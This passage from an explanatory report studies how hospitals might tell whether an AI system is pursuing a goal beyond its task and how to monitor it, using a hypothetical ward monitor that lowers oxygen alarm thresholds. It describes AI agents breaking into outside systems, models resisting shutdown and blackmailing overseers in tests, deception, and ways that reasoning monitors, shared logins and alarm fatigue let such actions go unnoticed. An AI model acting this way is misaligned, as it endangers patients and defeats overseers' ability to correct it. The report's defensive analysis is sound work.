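Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. Incoherence here means variance's share of the total error, which is squared bias plus variance. Suppose a patient needs readings every four hours. A system that recommends twelve hours every time has a squared bias of 64, no variance and an incoherence of 0. If it recommends two hours in half the runs and six in the other half, its average is right, all the error is variance, and its incoherence is 1. A system that alternates between four hours and twelve has an incoherence of 0.5.

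On science questions, coding tasks and safety tests, the models' errors became more scattered the longer they reasoned or the more steps they took. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were as scattered or more so. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

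Consistent errors don't prove that a system has a goal, since a bug or a wrong target can also produce the same error every time. Inconsistent steps don't rule out a goal either. A monitor might message the technician in one run and edit the standing orders in the next, but both steps reduce alarms. The hospital should therefore measure how much the results vary between runs, as well as how much the steps vary.

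### Predictions made in advance

Even a complete record of what a system did may not show why it did it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating such cases, describes two test cases in which models make the same payment. In one, the model has an instruction to secretly send money to an email address that differs by one letter from a friend's. In the other, the model honestly repays the friend, and the researchers then edit its record so that the friend's address has the wrong letter throughout.

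Dennett's intentional stance is the idea that talk of goals is justified when it helps to predict behaviour. This suggests a way to tell a goal from a fault. Before running a copy of the system, investigators can write down what each explanation predicts.

*Model Incrimination* reports an investigation of this kind into the language model Kimi K2 Thinking. According to the post, the model had to add an automatic checker to some software and then save a small file. The software already contained many errors, so the checker blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model worked around the checker instead of fixing the errors, and its written reasoning included remarks that fixing them would be a lot of work.

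The workarounds became steadily rarer as the number of errors fell, which is what we would expect if the model was avoiding effort. If it had misunderstood its instructions, it should sometimes have said that someone else in its position should leave the errors alone, but it never did. The researchers then let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, because a model that knew it was cheating might choose a narrow review more often after a workaround. This model didn't, though the researchers caution that it could have recognised the test.

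The researchers call a harmful act misalignment only if the system knew it was going against the user's intention. Otherwise, they call it a mistake. The three-part test for an out-of-task intervention doesn't require such knowledge. For example, the ward monitor might lower the oxygen thresholds, believing that the hospital would approve. The researchers would call that a mistake, but the monitor would still have stepped outside its job in a way that served its objective.

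On the ward, investigators could predict that a monitor trying to keep the number of alarms low will ask for access more often on nights when its ordinary advice isn't enough to do so. If it asks just as often on quiet nights, a scheduled script or a learned habit becomes a more likely explanation.

### Changing what an action achieves

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

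The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It goes the way it chose 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, compared with 30% if it chooses left. If the ice changes so that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time, left becomes the better choice. A mouse that wants the cheese and has learned about the change will switch to left, while one with a fixed habit will keep choosing right.

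A thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on as the room gets colder. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They likewise count most trained policies together with their training process, because a policy can't adapt once training stops, but training would have produced a different policy if the policy's actions had affected the world differently.

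The check therefore depends on the kind of system. Engineers would have to retrain a copy of a program that learned to choose treatments through rewards, using a changed simulator. A language-model agent may adapt within a single run if it can see the new results.

For the ward monitor, engineers could set up a simulated ward where the software counts every skipped reading as an alarm, so that longer gaps between readings raise the count. A monitor that aims for a low alarm count should shorten the gaps once its data show this, while one that has only learned to recommend twelve-hour gaps should keep recommending them. In another run, the engineers could disconnect the settings page so that changing the thresholds has no effect, and check whether the monitor still requests access.

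The engineers could also have the simulated technician refuse every request. The monitor might then go back to its job, ask somebody else or edit the standing orders. Trying another route would suggest a goal beyond its task, but ordinary software can also do this by following a list of fallback steps. Such a list would keep running after its steps had stopped reducing alarms, so the engineers need to change the steps' effects as well as block the route.

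Under the definition, an earlier remedy for unwanted influence also has a weakness. The remedy scores a recommender on the clicks that a separate model predicts. If that model learned from past users, a change in how people react to posts would change its predictions and therefore the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the recommender could then still be influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

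A decoy can help show whether a system is pursuing a goal or following a habit. Arghal and colleagues gave their agent one maze with two equally short routes, one of which passed a key that opened nothing. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in an identical maze without a key. If the ward monitor also accepted a login that couldn't help it reduce alarms, its requests for access would be weaker evidence that its goal was to reduce them.

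### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157. On both flights, software called MCAS pushed the nose down against the pilots' efforts. The Lion Air crew brought the nose back up more than 20 times, and each time the software soon pushed it down again. Someone in the cockpit could easily have thought the aircraft was trying to dive.

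MCAS followed a fixed rule. A sensor on the side of the aircraft measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, the software tilted the tailplane to lower the nose. The pilots could interrupt it with a switch, but if the reading was still too high five seconds after they released the switch, the software acted again. The sensor was faulty and its readings stayed too high, so the software kept lowering the nose.

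The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They cut the power to the motor that moved the tailplane and flew on to their destination. MCAS did not then lower the nose by other means, but this proves little, because it controlled nothing else. It is more revealing that its commands depended on the sensor reading and not on their effect on the aircraft. A correct reading would have stopped them at once, but on the flight that crashed they continued even as they drove the aircraft towards the sea.

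After the crashes, Boeing changed the software to compare the sensors on both sides and limited how often it could act. Kenton and colleagues look for this kind of adaptation, but here the engineers made the change, not the software. The case also shows that a system can be unsafe even when a goal has been ruled out, since a rule with a bad input killed 346 people.

### Measuring how well a goal fits

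MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, put a number on Dennett's idea. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

MEG = largest average of [log P(choice) − log(1/number of options)]

P is the probability that a model of a goal-seeker assigns to the system's choice. For a single decision, P is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β is the model's competence. At β = 0, the model chooses at random, and at a very high β it almost always picks the best option. The observer uses whichever β best predicts the system's choices, so the measure can detect a goal even in a system that pursues it clumsily.

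A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. One that always finds it scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because the measure reflects only how unlikely its behaviour is to be accidental. A system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect.

Engineers could use MEG to compare two possible goals for the ward monitor: choosing the gap with fewer alarms and choosing the gap the patient needs. Suppose they simulate cases in which the monitor chooses between two gaps, every wrong choice is equally bad, and the two goals favour different gaps 40% of the time. If the monitor picks the gap with fewer alarms in 95% of cases and the gap the patient needs in 60%, it scores 0.49 for the first goal and only 0.02 for the second. The scores would be identical if both goals favoured the same gap in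 every case.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove a result implying that, if the monitor can affect alarms only through the number of readings, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards the number of readings as towards alarms. Engineers could therefore find evidence in the readings without waiting for a month of alarm counts. But they could not tell from behaviour alone whether fewer readings are a means or an end for the monitor.

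The measure has serious limits. Engineers can't calculate it from old records alone, because they need to run other policies in the same environment. It also provides little evidence of a goal that is easy to reach. In a small grid world, the score for the programmed goal fell as the researchers enlarged the target area, because more policies could reach it. The choice of variables can also determine the result. Any fixed rule gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of producing its own outputs, and a system that is pursuing a goal can look aimless if the variables leave that goal out.

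*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a network's internals. The dependence on variables supports this argument to some extent, since an engineer has to decide what might count as a goal before calculating anything. But a hospital needs to know whether the monitor will find another way to quieten the alarms once the settings page is closed, and it can test that directly without settling what the monitor's goal really is.

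### Raising the stakes

If the monitor oversteps to meet its target, it should do so more often when the target matters more. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) tested the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on conflicts where it had to do some harm or give up its goal. The researchers first had the model compare goals with each other and harms with each other, and used the results to score each goal's importance and each harm's severity. These scores explained more than half of the variation in how the model resolved conflicts held back for testing.

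Engineers could test a copy of the ward monitor, changing only the sentence about how much keeping alarms low matters. If the monitor requests access more often when that sentence is stronger, that would suggest the requests serve the target. Requests caused by a fault that mixes up record numbers should not change with the wording. However, the finding about importance and severity comes from one model giving one-word answers to short written dilemmas.

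Jaipersaud and Creager also show how a low rate of harm can mislead. They split it into two factors:

harmful runs = runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

Suppose that in 200 runs, the copy of the monitor finds the settings page only 10 times and changes the thresholds in 4 of those runs. It changed them in 40% of the runs where it had the choice, so the overall rate of 2% would be falsely reassuring. When the researchers put their model in a simulated mailbox, low rates of harm mostly came from runs where it never reached a decision, not from refusals.

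All these checks require a faithful copy of the original situation. The hospital or supplier must have saved the full message history and the state of the files, and somebody has to simulate the live systems and the technician's replies. Another language model could play the technician, but the monitor might respond differently to an imitation.

### How sure could a hospital be?

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 odd episodes comes from a system pursuing a goal outside its task. Of a million odd episodes, 100 would have this cause and 999,900 would have others. Suppose also that the pattern on the ward (fewer alarms, longer gaps and a request for access) appears in 50% of the goal cases and 1% of the others. It would then appear in 50 goal cases and 9,999 others. So although the pattern is 50 times more likely when the system has such a goal, the probability that this ward's case involves one is about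 0.5%.

The engineers then block the monitor's route on a copy, and the monitor finds another route. If 80% of goal-pursuing systems would do this but only 0.4% of the others, the result is 200 times as likely if the system is pursuing a goal. About 40 cases of each kind remain, so the probability that it is pursuing a goal rises to about 50%.

Multiplying the ratios like this is valid only if the two tests are independent. If both depend on the same misleading log, the second may add very little. With a ratio of 5 instead of 200, the probability would reach only 2.4%.

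The starting figure matters as much as the tests, and it depends on the kind of system. Language-model agents have already escalated from lookups to break-ins on real websites, so a hospital might start at 1 in 100 for an agent with live access. The same two results would then raise the probability to about 34% and 99%. A predictor like eCARTv5 can't send messages, so it could not have sent the request to the technician, whatever the tests showed.

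A hospital should restore the oxygen thresholds immediately, whatever lowered them. It can also remove the monitor's access to the settings page long before it is sure of the cause, because doing so has almost no downside. A 0.5% probability that the monitor is deceptive may be enough to justify removing its access, but it is not enough to accuse the supplier of selling a deceptive machine.

### How observers go wrong

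People often see purpose in behaviour that has a more ordinary cause. In one test, models solving maths problems sometimes disabled their shutdown mechanism, which looked like an attempt to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examined the same test with the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. It found that the model had treated the maths problems as its main job, and that the resistance stopped once the prompt said shutdown took priority.

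*If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten alarming cases with harmless or partly harmless explanations. In one, people were about to delete Claude Opus 4.1, and it blackmailed them in 86% of runs. The prompt included an instruction to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without that instruction, the rate fell to 18%. This fits the complaint by Summerfield and colleagues that laboratory scenarios can prompt the behaviour they are meant to detect. But 18% is still a high rate, and the blackmail that occurred without the instruction also needs an explanation.

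Investigators can also be too quick to dismiss a case as a fault. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, several of which sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Wording affected the results here too, but the models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where operators normally put their rules. In a discussion of *Why did my model do that*, a researcher regretted writing that confusion explained the behaviour of o3, an OpenAI model, because the evidence was consistent with confusion but "far from conclusive".

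Developers with full access to a model can also fail to find the reason for its behaviour. Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its own models and could not identify a single root cause. It has also run thousands of automated investigations that edit a prompt to see what changes a model's behaviour, but it does not treat the resulting explanations as established fact.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues scored reports from social media using a classifier instructed to treat uncertain cases as ordinary errors. This default is sensible for most current systems, but they expect incompetence to become a less plausible explanation for some behaviour as models improve. A hospital that always assumes a fault would eventually miss a real case of a system acting on a goal beyond its task.

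On a ward, however, the more likely mistake is to ask no questions because the figures look good. Jan Beger's *The Question Your Validation Can't Answer* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians, published in *NEJM AI* in May 2026. All had been trained in using AI and were free to ignore its advice. When the advice contained planted errors, their diagnostic accuracy fell from 84.9% to 73.3%. Accuracy on the leading diagnosis fell from 90.5% to 76.1%, or about one extra wrong diagnosis in every seven cases. Beger works for GE HealthCare, which sells AI products to hospitals, so he has little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

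The physicians in that trial could at least diagnose the case themselves. A nurse who follows a twelve-hour gap collects less of the information that would show the gap was too long, and the falling alarm count gives her and her manager another reason to trust the monitor. Warnings like those from the sepsis system TREWS may save lives, so routinely ignoring the advice isn't a good answer. The ward could instead ask nurses to choose a gap for one patient in twenty before they see the monitor's recommendation. If they keep choosing four hours where the monitor recommends twelve, someone should find out why.

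## Which monitoring methods could detect it, and how reliably?

Asking nurses to choose a gap before they see the ward monitor's recommendation takes little effort, but it tests only the recommendation and would not reveal that the monitor had lowered the oxygen thresholds. Seven other methods test different parts of what a system does.

| Method | What it observes | Systems it suits |
|---|---|---|
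| Tracking accuracy and drift | Predictions compared with recorded outcomes, and changes in the incoming data | Fixed predictors |
| Independent outcome measures | Patients' health, through records the system cannot affect | All four kinds |
| A silent copy or a withheld group | Differences between care with the system and care without it | Fixed predictors and systems that learn treatment by reward |
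| Logging actions against a written scope | Each action, login and message | Language models with tools, and controllers |
| Reading stated reasoning | The text a model writes before it acts | Language models only |
| Activation probes | The numbers inside a network | Neural networks whose internals engineers can read |
| Bulk review of past records | Stored transcripts of earlier runs | Mainly language models |

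A hospital can often use the first three methods without the supplier's help. It needs that help for most of the others, because the supplier holds the model and often the only record of the model's steps.

### Accuracy can rise while patients get worse

Staff track a model's accuracy by regularly comparing its predictions with what happened to the patients. They also check for drift by comparing incoming data with the model's training data. If patients are now ten years older on average, for example, the model may no longer rank their risks well. These checks catch many ordinary faults, such as a change in the units a laboratory uses to report a result.

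They could easily miss the ward monitor's intervention, because the outcomes come from the patients' charts, which depend on how often nurses take readings. Suppose 60 patients deteriorate on the ward each month, regardless of the gap between readings.

| | Four-hour gaps | Twelve-hour gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 60 | 60 |
| Deteriorations that reach the chart | 57 | 30 |
| Charted deteriorations that the monitor had predicted | 48 | 27 |
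| Detection rate that the hospital calculates | 84% | 90% |
| Charted and predicted, as a share of all 60 | 80% | 45% |

The calculated rate goes up because nurses still take frequent readings from the patients the monitor rates as high-risk, so most of the problems recorded in the chart are ones the monitor predicted. When other patients develop problems, some recover before anyone notices, and some go to intensive care late.

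A drift check could raise suspicion if it counted readings. But a manager who has approved longer gaps would expect fewer of them.

The hospital needs to track an outcome that the monitor can change only by changing patients' health. Unplanned transfers to intensive care meet this condition, as long as the monitor can't access that unit's records. A single ward has too few transfers to spot a rise quickly, but a hospital group can pool data from its wards. If ten wards with the same monitor normally had 40 transfers a month in total, an increase of half would bring that to 60. If the underlying rate were still 40, chance would produce 60 or more in only about one month in 500.

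Spot checks would be faster. A nurse could take a handheld oxygen meter to 100 patients at random times and count those who have low oxygen but no alarm. Suppose she found two such patients before the monitor lowered the thresholds and ten afterwards. If the true rate were still 2%, she would find ten or more in fewer than one in 10,000 sets of checks. This method works because the handheld meter has no connection to the monitor.

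Thongprayoon and colleagues argue that hospitals shouldn't evaluate clinical agents as if they were predictive models. They want evaluations to prioritize patients' outcomes, the time from a problem to an action, and the quality of clinicians' oversight. Their paper doesn't test whether such measures catch more problems, but the ward example supports the proposal.

Outcome measures suit all four kinds of system because they don't depend on how a system caused the harm. For the same reason, they can't identify the cause, since transfers also rise in a bad flu season.

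### Comparing care with and without the system

A silent copy is a second version of the system that runs on the same patient records but doesn't show staff its output. The hospital could use the version of the ward monitor it approved as the silent copy, without access to messaging or settings. If the live monitor starts recommending twelve-hour gaps where the silent copy recommends four-hour gaps, something has changed since the approval.

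Comparing the live system with an earlier copy works well for a predictor that the supplier retrains or a treatment program that keeps learning. It works badly when the problem was there from the start, because both versions have the same flaw and will produce matching outputs. The copy also uses charts that the live system has influenced. If nurses have stopped taking readings at night, neither version will have those readings.

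Withholding the monitor from a random group of patients is more informative. The hospital keeps that group on standard four-hour readings and compares their health with that of the rest. If each group has 2,000 patients, and 60 with the monitor go to intensive care unexpectedly compared with 40 without it, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in 20. A hospital therefore needs thousands of patients to detect even a 50% increase in a rare event. The comparison is fair even during a flu season because the flu affects both groups. It would also reveal the harm from the radiotherapy model whose accuracy rose while patients died, because patients managed without the model would still receive treatment and more of them would survive.

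The hospital should randomise whole wards rather than individual patients when a system has any way of affecting a whole ward. If the monitor lowers the oxygen thresholds for everyone on a ward, it also endangers the patients there who are in the control group. Both groups then get worse, and the difference between them shrinks.

If the sepsis alerts from TREWS save lives, patients without them are worse off, so a hospital could reasonably limit a comparison without alerts to the first few months. Patients with type 1 diabetes can't go without insulin, so a hospital testing a new insulin controller could randomly assign them to it or to the previous one.

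### Checking actions against a written scope

The hospital can record each action a language-model agent takes as it happens, so it doesn't have to wait for patients to get worse. Software can compare every action with a written list of what the agent may do. For the ward monitor, the list might include reading vital signs, writing a recommended time and messaging the nurses on duty. Opening the settings page for the oxygen sensors isn't on the list, so a simple rule would raise an alert without anyone having to judge the agent's motives. The message to the night technician would also raise an alert, because he is not a nurse on duty.

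This method is weaker when harm comes through permitted actions. Recommending a twelve-hour gap is permitted unless the list sets a maximum, and messaging a nurse on duty is permitted even if the message persuades the nurse to change the orders. For an insulin controller, the written scope is a few dose limits, which engineers can build into the pump.

In several security exercises in 2026, Anthropic's Claude models had to find a secret on a practice machine. Their prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), the prompts set no limits on where a model could look. A monitor would therefore have had no written scope to check the models' actions against.

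Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company now asks the organisations that test its unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards to state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt. They should give the same information to a monitor that follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes outside these limits, the monitor should alert a person and end the run. Anthropic also recommends phrasing limits as instructions ("you should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

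The company has built its own classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape a test environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's tests, its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. That result is encouraging but limited, because engineers built the monitors after the incidents and knew what to look for.

Anthropic's coding product has a different classifier that judges each proposed action and denies those that look dangerous. It was not designed for these incidents, so its results may better indicate how a monitor handles something nobody foresaw. It would have blocked the model in two of the three incidents Anthropic tested it on, and it mostly failed to block it in the third.

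OpenAI ran a similar test on its own agents. It recreated a small set of internal sessions in which a model had gone against its users' intentions, but with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. In one miss, the model noticed that a resource was missing and, without a good reason, began connecting to its user's other machines. It also tried and failed to connect to other employees' machines. That may be minor inside a software company, but a hospital would probably take it more seriously if an agent tried to get into another department's systems.

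It also matters who reviews an alert. IT Brief New Zealand reports that when OpenAI's monitor pauses a long session, the user reviews the case and decides whether the model may continue. A programmer usually knows what the session was for, but on a hospital ward at night, the user could be the technician who has just granted the model access, so someone else should review the pause.

### Reading the model's reasoning

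A log of actions shows that the monitor requested access, but not why. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can check this text for signs that the first is departing from its task. For example, the ward monitor's reasoning might mention that lower thresholds would reduce the number of alarms, while its message mentions only maintenance.

In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* that a monitor with access to a model's reasoning caught 95% of known cheating on coding tasks, compared with 60% for a monitor that had access only to actions and outputs. OpenAI has since used a model to review tens of millions of agent interactions and flag those that depart from what the user wanted, according to AiNews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents*.

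In 2026, Anthropic tested new reasoning monitors on its own incidents. They caught all but the one that worried the company most, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository and 15 real systems installed it. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true.

Reasoning can also be uninformative without being false. In a fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked systems unrelated to its exercise. Anthropic found that in 87% of the passages of reasoning, the model described the targets as part of the exercise. It raised the possibility that they belonged to somebody else in only 1% and never questioned whether it had permission, so a search of the text for an admission of wrongdoing would have found almost nothing.

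Developers report that stated reasoning has become a less reliable guide to behaviour in some new models. Anthropic regrets relying on it too much in July, when it first explained the incidents by what the models said they believed.

In one of the company's later experiments, separate copies of Mythos 5 were given the results of each step in isolation, without the reasoning behind them. These copies were much more likely to identify signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident. This suggests that a hospital's monitor could usefully judge each action twice, once with the explanation and once without. Without the explanation, the ward monitor's step is just a scheduling program requesting access to the alarm settings, and most people would stop it.

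### Reading the network itself

Probes are small classifiers that read a model's activations, so their evidence doesn't depend on what the model writes. To monitor for a property such as deception, engineers train a probe on examples with and without that property, then run it while the model works. Researchers have used probes to read an agent's planned route in the puzzle game Sokoban.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3, an open language model with 70 billion parameters. The training examples were simple, such as contrasting instructions to be honest or dishonest. The tests were more realistic and included a model concealing insider trading. When the researchers set the threshold so that the probe wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. They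 still judged this too weak for a robust defence.

Anthropic reports that in 2026 it ran probe classifiers on its own models' actions from the incidents, leaving out the instructions. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript of the three main incidents, and a single flag is enough to end a session. However, the classifiers are meant to detect hacking, and the assigned task was itself a hacking exercise. Many of the flagged turns came before the model had reached the public internet. The result is therefore good evidence that the classifiers can recognise an attack, but weak evidence that they can recognise when a model goes beyond its task. Anthropic doesn't use them in security exercises because they would flag so much legitimate work.

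In a hospital, a probe for hacking should rarely raise false alarms, because nothing in a ward monitor's job resembles hacking. A deception probe might also detect the false claim about routine maintenance. But there would be no deception to detect if the monitor asked for access honestly or simply recommended longer gaps.

Anthropic's wider study of activations produced only weak evidence, which in some cases suggested that Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state or inconsistent with it. Probes also need access to the model's activations, which a hospital usually doesn't have, and researchers have to recheck the probes when the supplier changes the model. Predictors and controllers built as neural networks have activations too, but measuring outcomes is a much simpler way to check a system with one or two outputs.

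### Searching old records

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI began searching its records for other cases. Information Age reports that the records total about 50 petabytes and that the review uses around 7,000 specialised processors, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), AI systems first filter the possible cases, and human investigators then examine the evidence.

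By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. Some of them may not have been broken into, because OpenAI also sends a notice when it can't tell whether the information an agent reached was meant to be public. It's also hard to tell from this number how many cases the review has missed.

The review found the entry into the Medicare portal, which the agency had not noticed, but it is slow. OpenAI expected it to take months, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reported that the company was still establishing the full extent of the activity two months after it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. On the day of that report, OpenAI announced that agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent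 Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays reporting by the *Guardian*, agents reached unpublished bushfire data on a New South Wales government site in June, but OpenAI did not discover this until 29 September.

Some of the delay was unrelated to the volume of data, and better detection would not have prevented it, because people had already detected part of the problem. OpenAI says that in late May an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The security team closed one route and removed exposed credentials, but the leaders who handled the response in July did not know about the board or understand its significance. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's technical report describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

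Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the missing transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage selected the 9.2 million, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents, and no others of similar or greater severity. The agreement is reassuring, but a model from the same family did the checking, and the first stage would have missed any intervention that didn't use the internet. A hospital copying this design would need a different filter, such as any login or change of settings.

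Before these incidents, Anthropic generally checked its evaluations by running automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling often misses rare events. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, so a random 1% sample would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of them.

Real-time alerts, unlike either review, can stop the action. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which would have left plenty of time to intervene. On a ward, an alert could let staff restore the oxygen thresholds within minutes, while a review three months later could only help explain what happened to the patients.

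Constant monitoring also takes a lot of computing. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new security controls, which include more use of models to monitor other models, add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training. A real-time monitor also finds only what its designers have set it up to look for. In a later review, people can apply what they have learned since, as OpenAI did when it went back to its June records after the July break-in.

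A hospital would have far less than 50 petabytes of data to review. If the ward monitor takes 2,000 actions a day, it produces 730,000 log entries a year, and a short program could check all of them against the written scope in an afternoon.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a group of hospitals runs agents that take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are out of task. A monitor that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would raise 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones a day, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. At five minutes each, checking them all would take about 84 hours a day, or more than ten people working eight-hour shifts. With the deception probe's 1% false-alarm rate, there would be about 10,000 false alarms a day.

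People who see a hundred false alarms for each real one start to dismiss the alarms. Anthropic found that its reviewers had done this with automated warnings about faulty training tasks, and some of those tasks stayed in use too long. The ward monitor's original purpose was to spare nurses the same problem with patients' alarms.

A narrower scope reduces the number of actions that need checking. Suppose the software lets the agents read only the charts of patients assigned to them, and these reads make up 95% of all actions. These reads can't fall outside the task, so the monitor can ignore them and check only the 50,000 actions that send, change or log in to something. False alarms fall to about 50. The monitor still catches nine out-of-task actions, because all such actions are in the group it checks.

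A second, slower check can then examine what the first one flags. This could be a stronger model given the full record of the run, or a rule that looks up whether anyone authorised the change. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real alarms and 2% of the false ones.

| | Actions checked | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor on everything | 1,000,000 | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
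| Narrower scope | 50,000 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| Narrower scope and a second check | 50,000, then about 59 | about 8 | about 1 | 89% |

With the second check, one person could review every alarm in a morning. But it would also miss about one real detection a day, so a hospital might use it to rank the alarms for review instead of discarding any. The calculation also assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently, which is a good reason to pair a reasoning monitor with a plain log of actions.

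An intervention usually takes several steps, and a monitor could detect it at any of them. On the ward, the system messaged the technician, opened the settings page and changed the thresholds. If each step had an independent 90% chance of raising an alarm, all three would go undetected only once in 1,000 attempts. The real miss rate would be higher, because a monitor that classifies the message as harmless may well classify opening the settings page as harmless too.

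### What hospital logs leave out

These monitoring methods all depend on complete records that name the right actor. Hospital logs often don't meet that standard because their designers expected a person behind every login.

The worst gap in detection on the ward would come from a shared account. Suppose the night technician lets the monitor use his login instead of giving it its own. If the monitor lowers the oxygen thresholds at 3 am, the log records the change under his name. Checking the log against the monitor's written scope would find nothing, because the log attributes no actions to the monitor. Investigators might suspect the technician, who might not remember letting the monitor use his login. The same problem arises when an agent drafts and files orders under a doctor's account.

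A hospital can avoid this by giving each agent its own identity and recording which person it acts for. In *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026), Sean Kelly of the security company Imprivata suggests credentials that let an agent do one task for a limited time. If the ward monitor's login covered only the scheduling page and expired after each shift, an attempt to use it anywhere else would fail, and the failure would be a useful log entry.

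Hospitals also can't log agents they don't know about. Bettelheim reports that 72% of 250 health security and AI strategy officials surveyed for Imprivata said AI tools or agents were going into use without formal IT approval. In the same survey, 28% of organisations already had agents in regular use and another 44% were trying them out. Imprivata sells access-control products, so it benefits from such findings, and "tools or agents" may include a chatbot that a doctor pastes a letter into.

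In 2024, a meeting assistant made by Otter joined a meeting of physicians at an Ontario hospital unnoticed, through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. The assistant was doing its ordinary job, so it did not act outside its task. But the hospital had no approved scope for it against which to check its actions.

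Some access may leave no record. PYMNTS's *Epic's AI Security Test Exposes Untraceable Patient Data Access*, relaying *The New York Times*, reports that the medical records company Epic tested its own software with Claude Mythos and found flaws in certain configurations of MyChart, its patient portal. The flaws could have let someone view patients' records without the access appearing in the audit trail. The article doesn't say that anyone had used them.

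AI developers have had similar gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one setting at Anthropic turned off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging of flagged requests for about 50,000 outside contractors. The company still had the raw transcripts, but nothing in them was marked for review. A hospital that turns off a monitor's ability to block, perhaps because blocking interrupts urgent care, should make sure the monitor still records what it flags.

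The log also needs to be stored where the agent can't change it. According to Bettelheim, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, claimed that the agent in the Medicare portal appeared to try to hide evidence of its actions. OpenAI had reported no evidence of deleted data in its email to the agency, and outsiders don't have the records to settle the question. A hospital could avoid this uncertainty by copying each entry, as the agent acts, to a separate system the agent has no login for.

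## Who is required to watch these systems and report what they do?

A secure log of the ward monitor's actions protects patients only if somebody is required to read it and report any problems. In medicine, these duties depend largely on whether the software counts as a medical device, which depends on what its maker says it is for.

### Intended use

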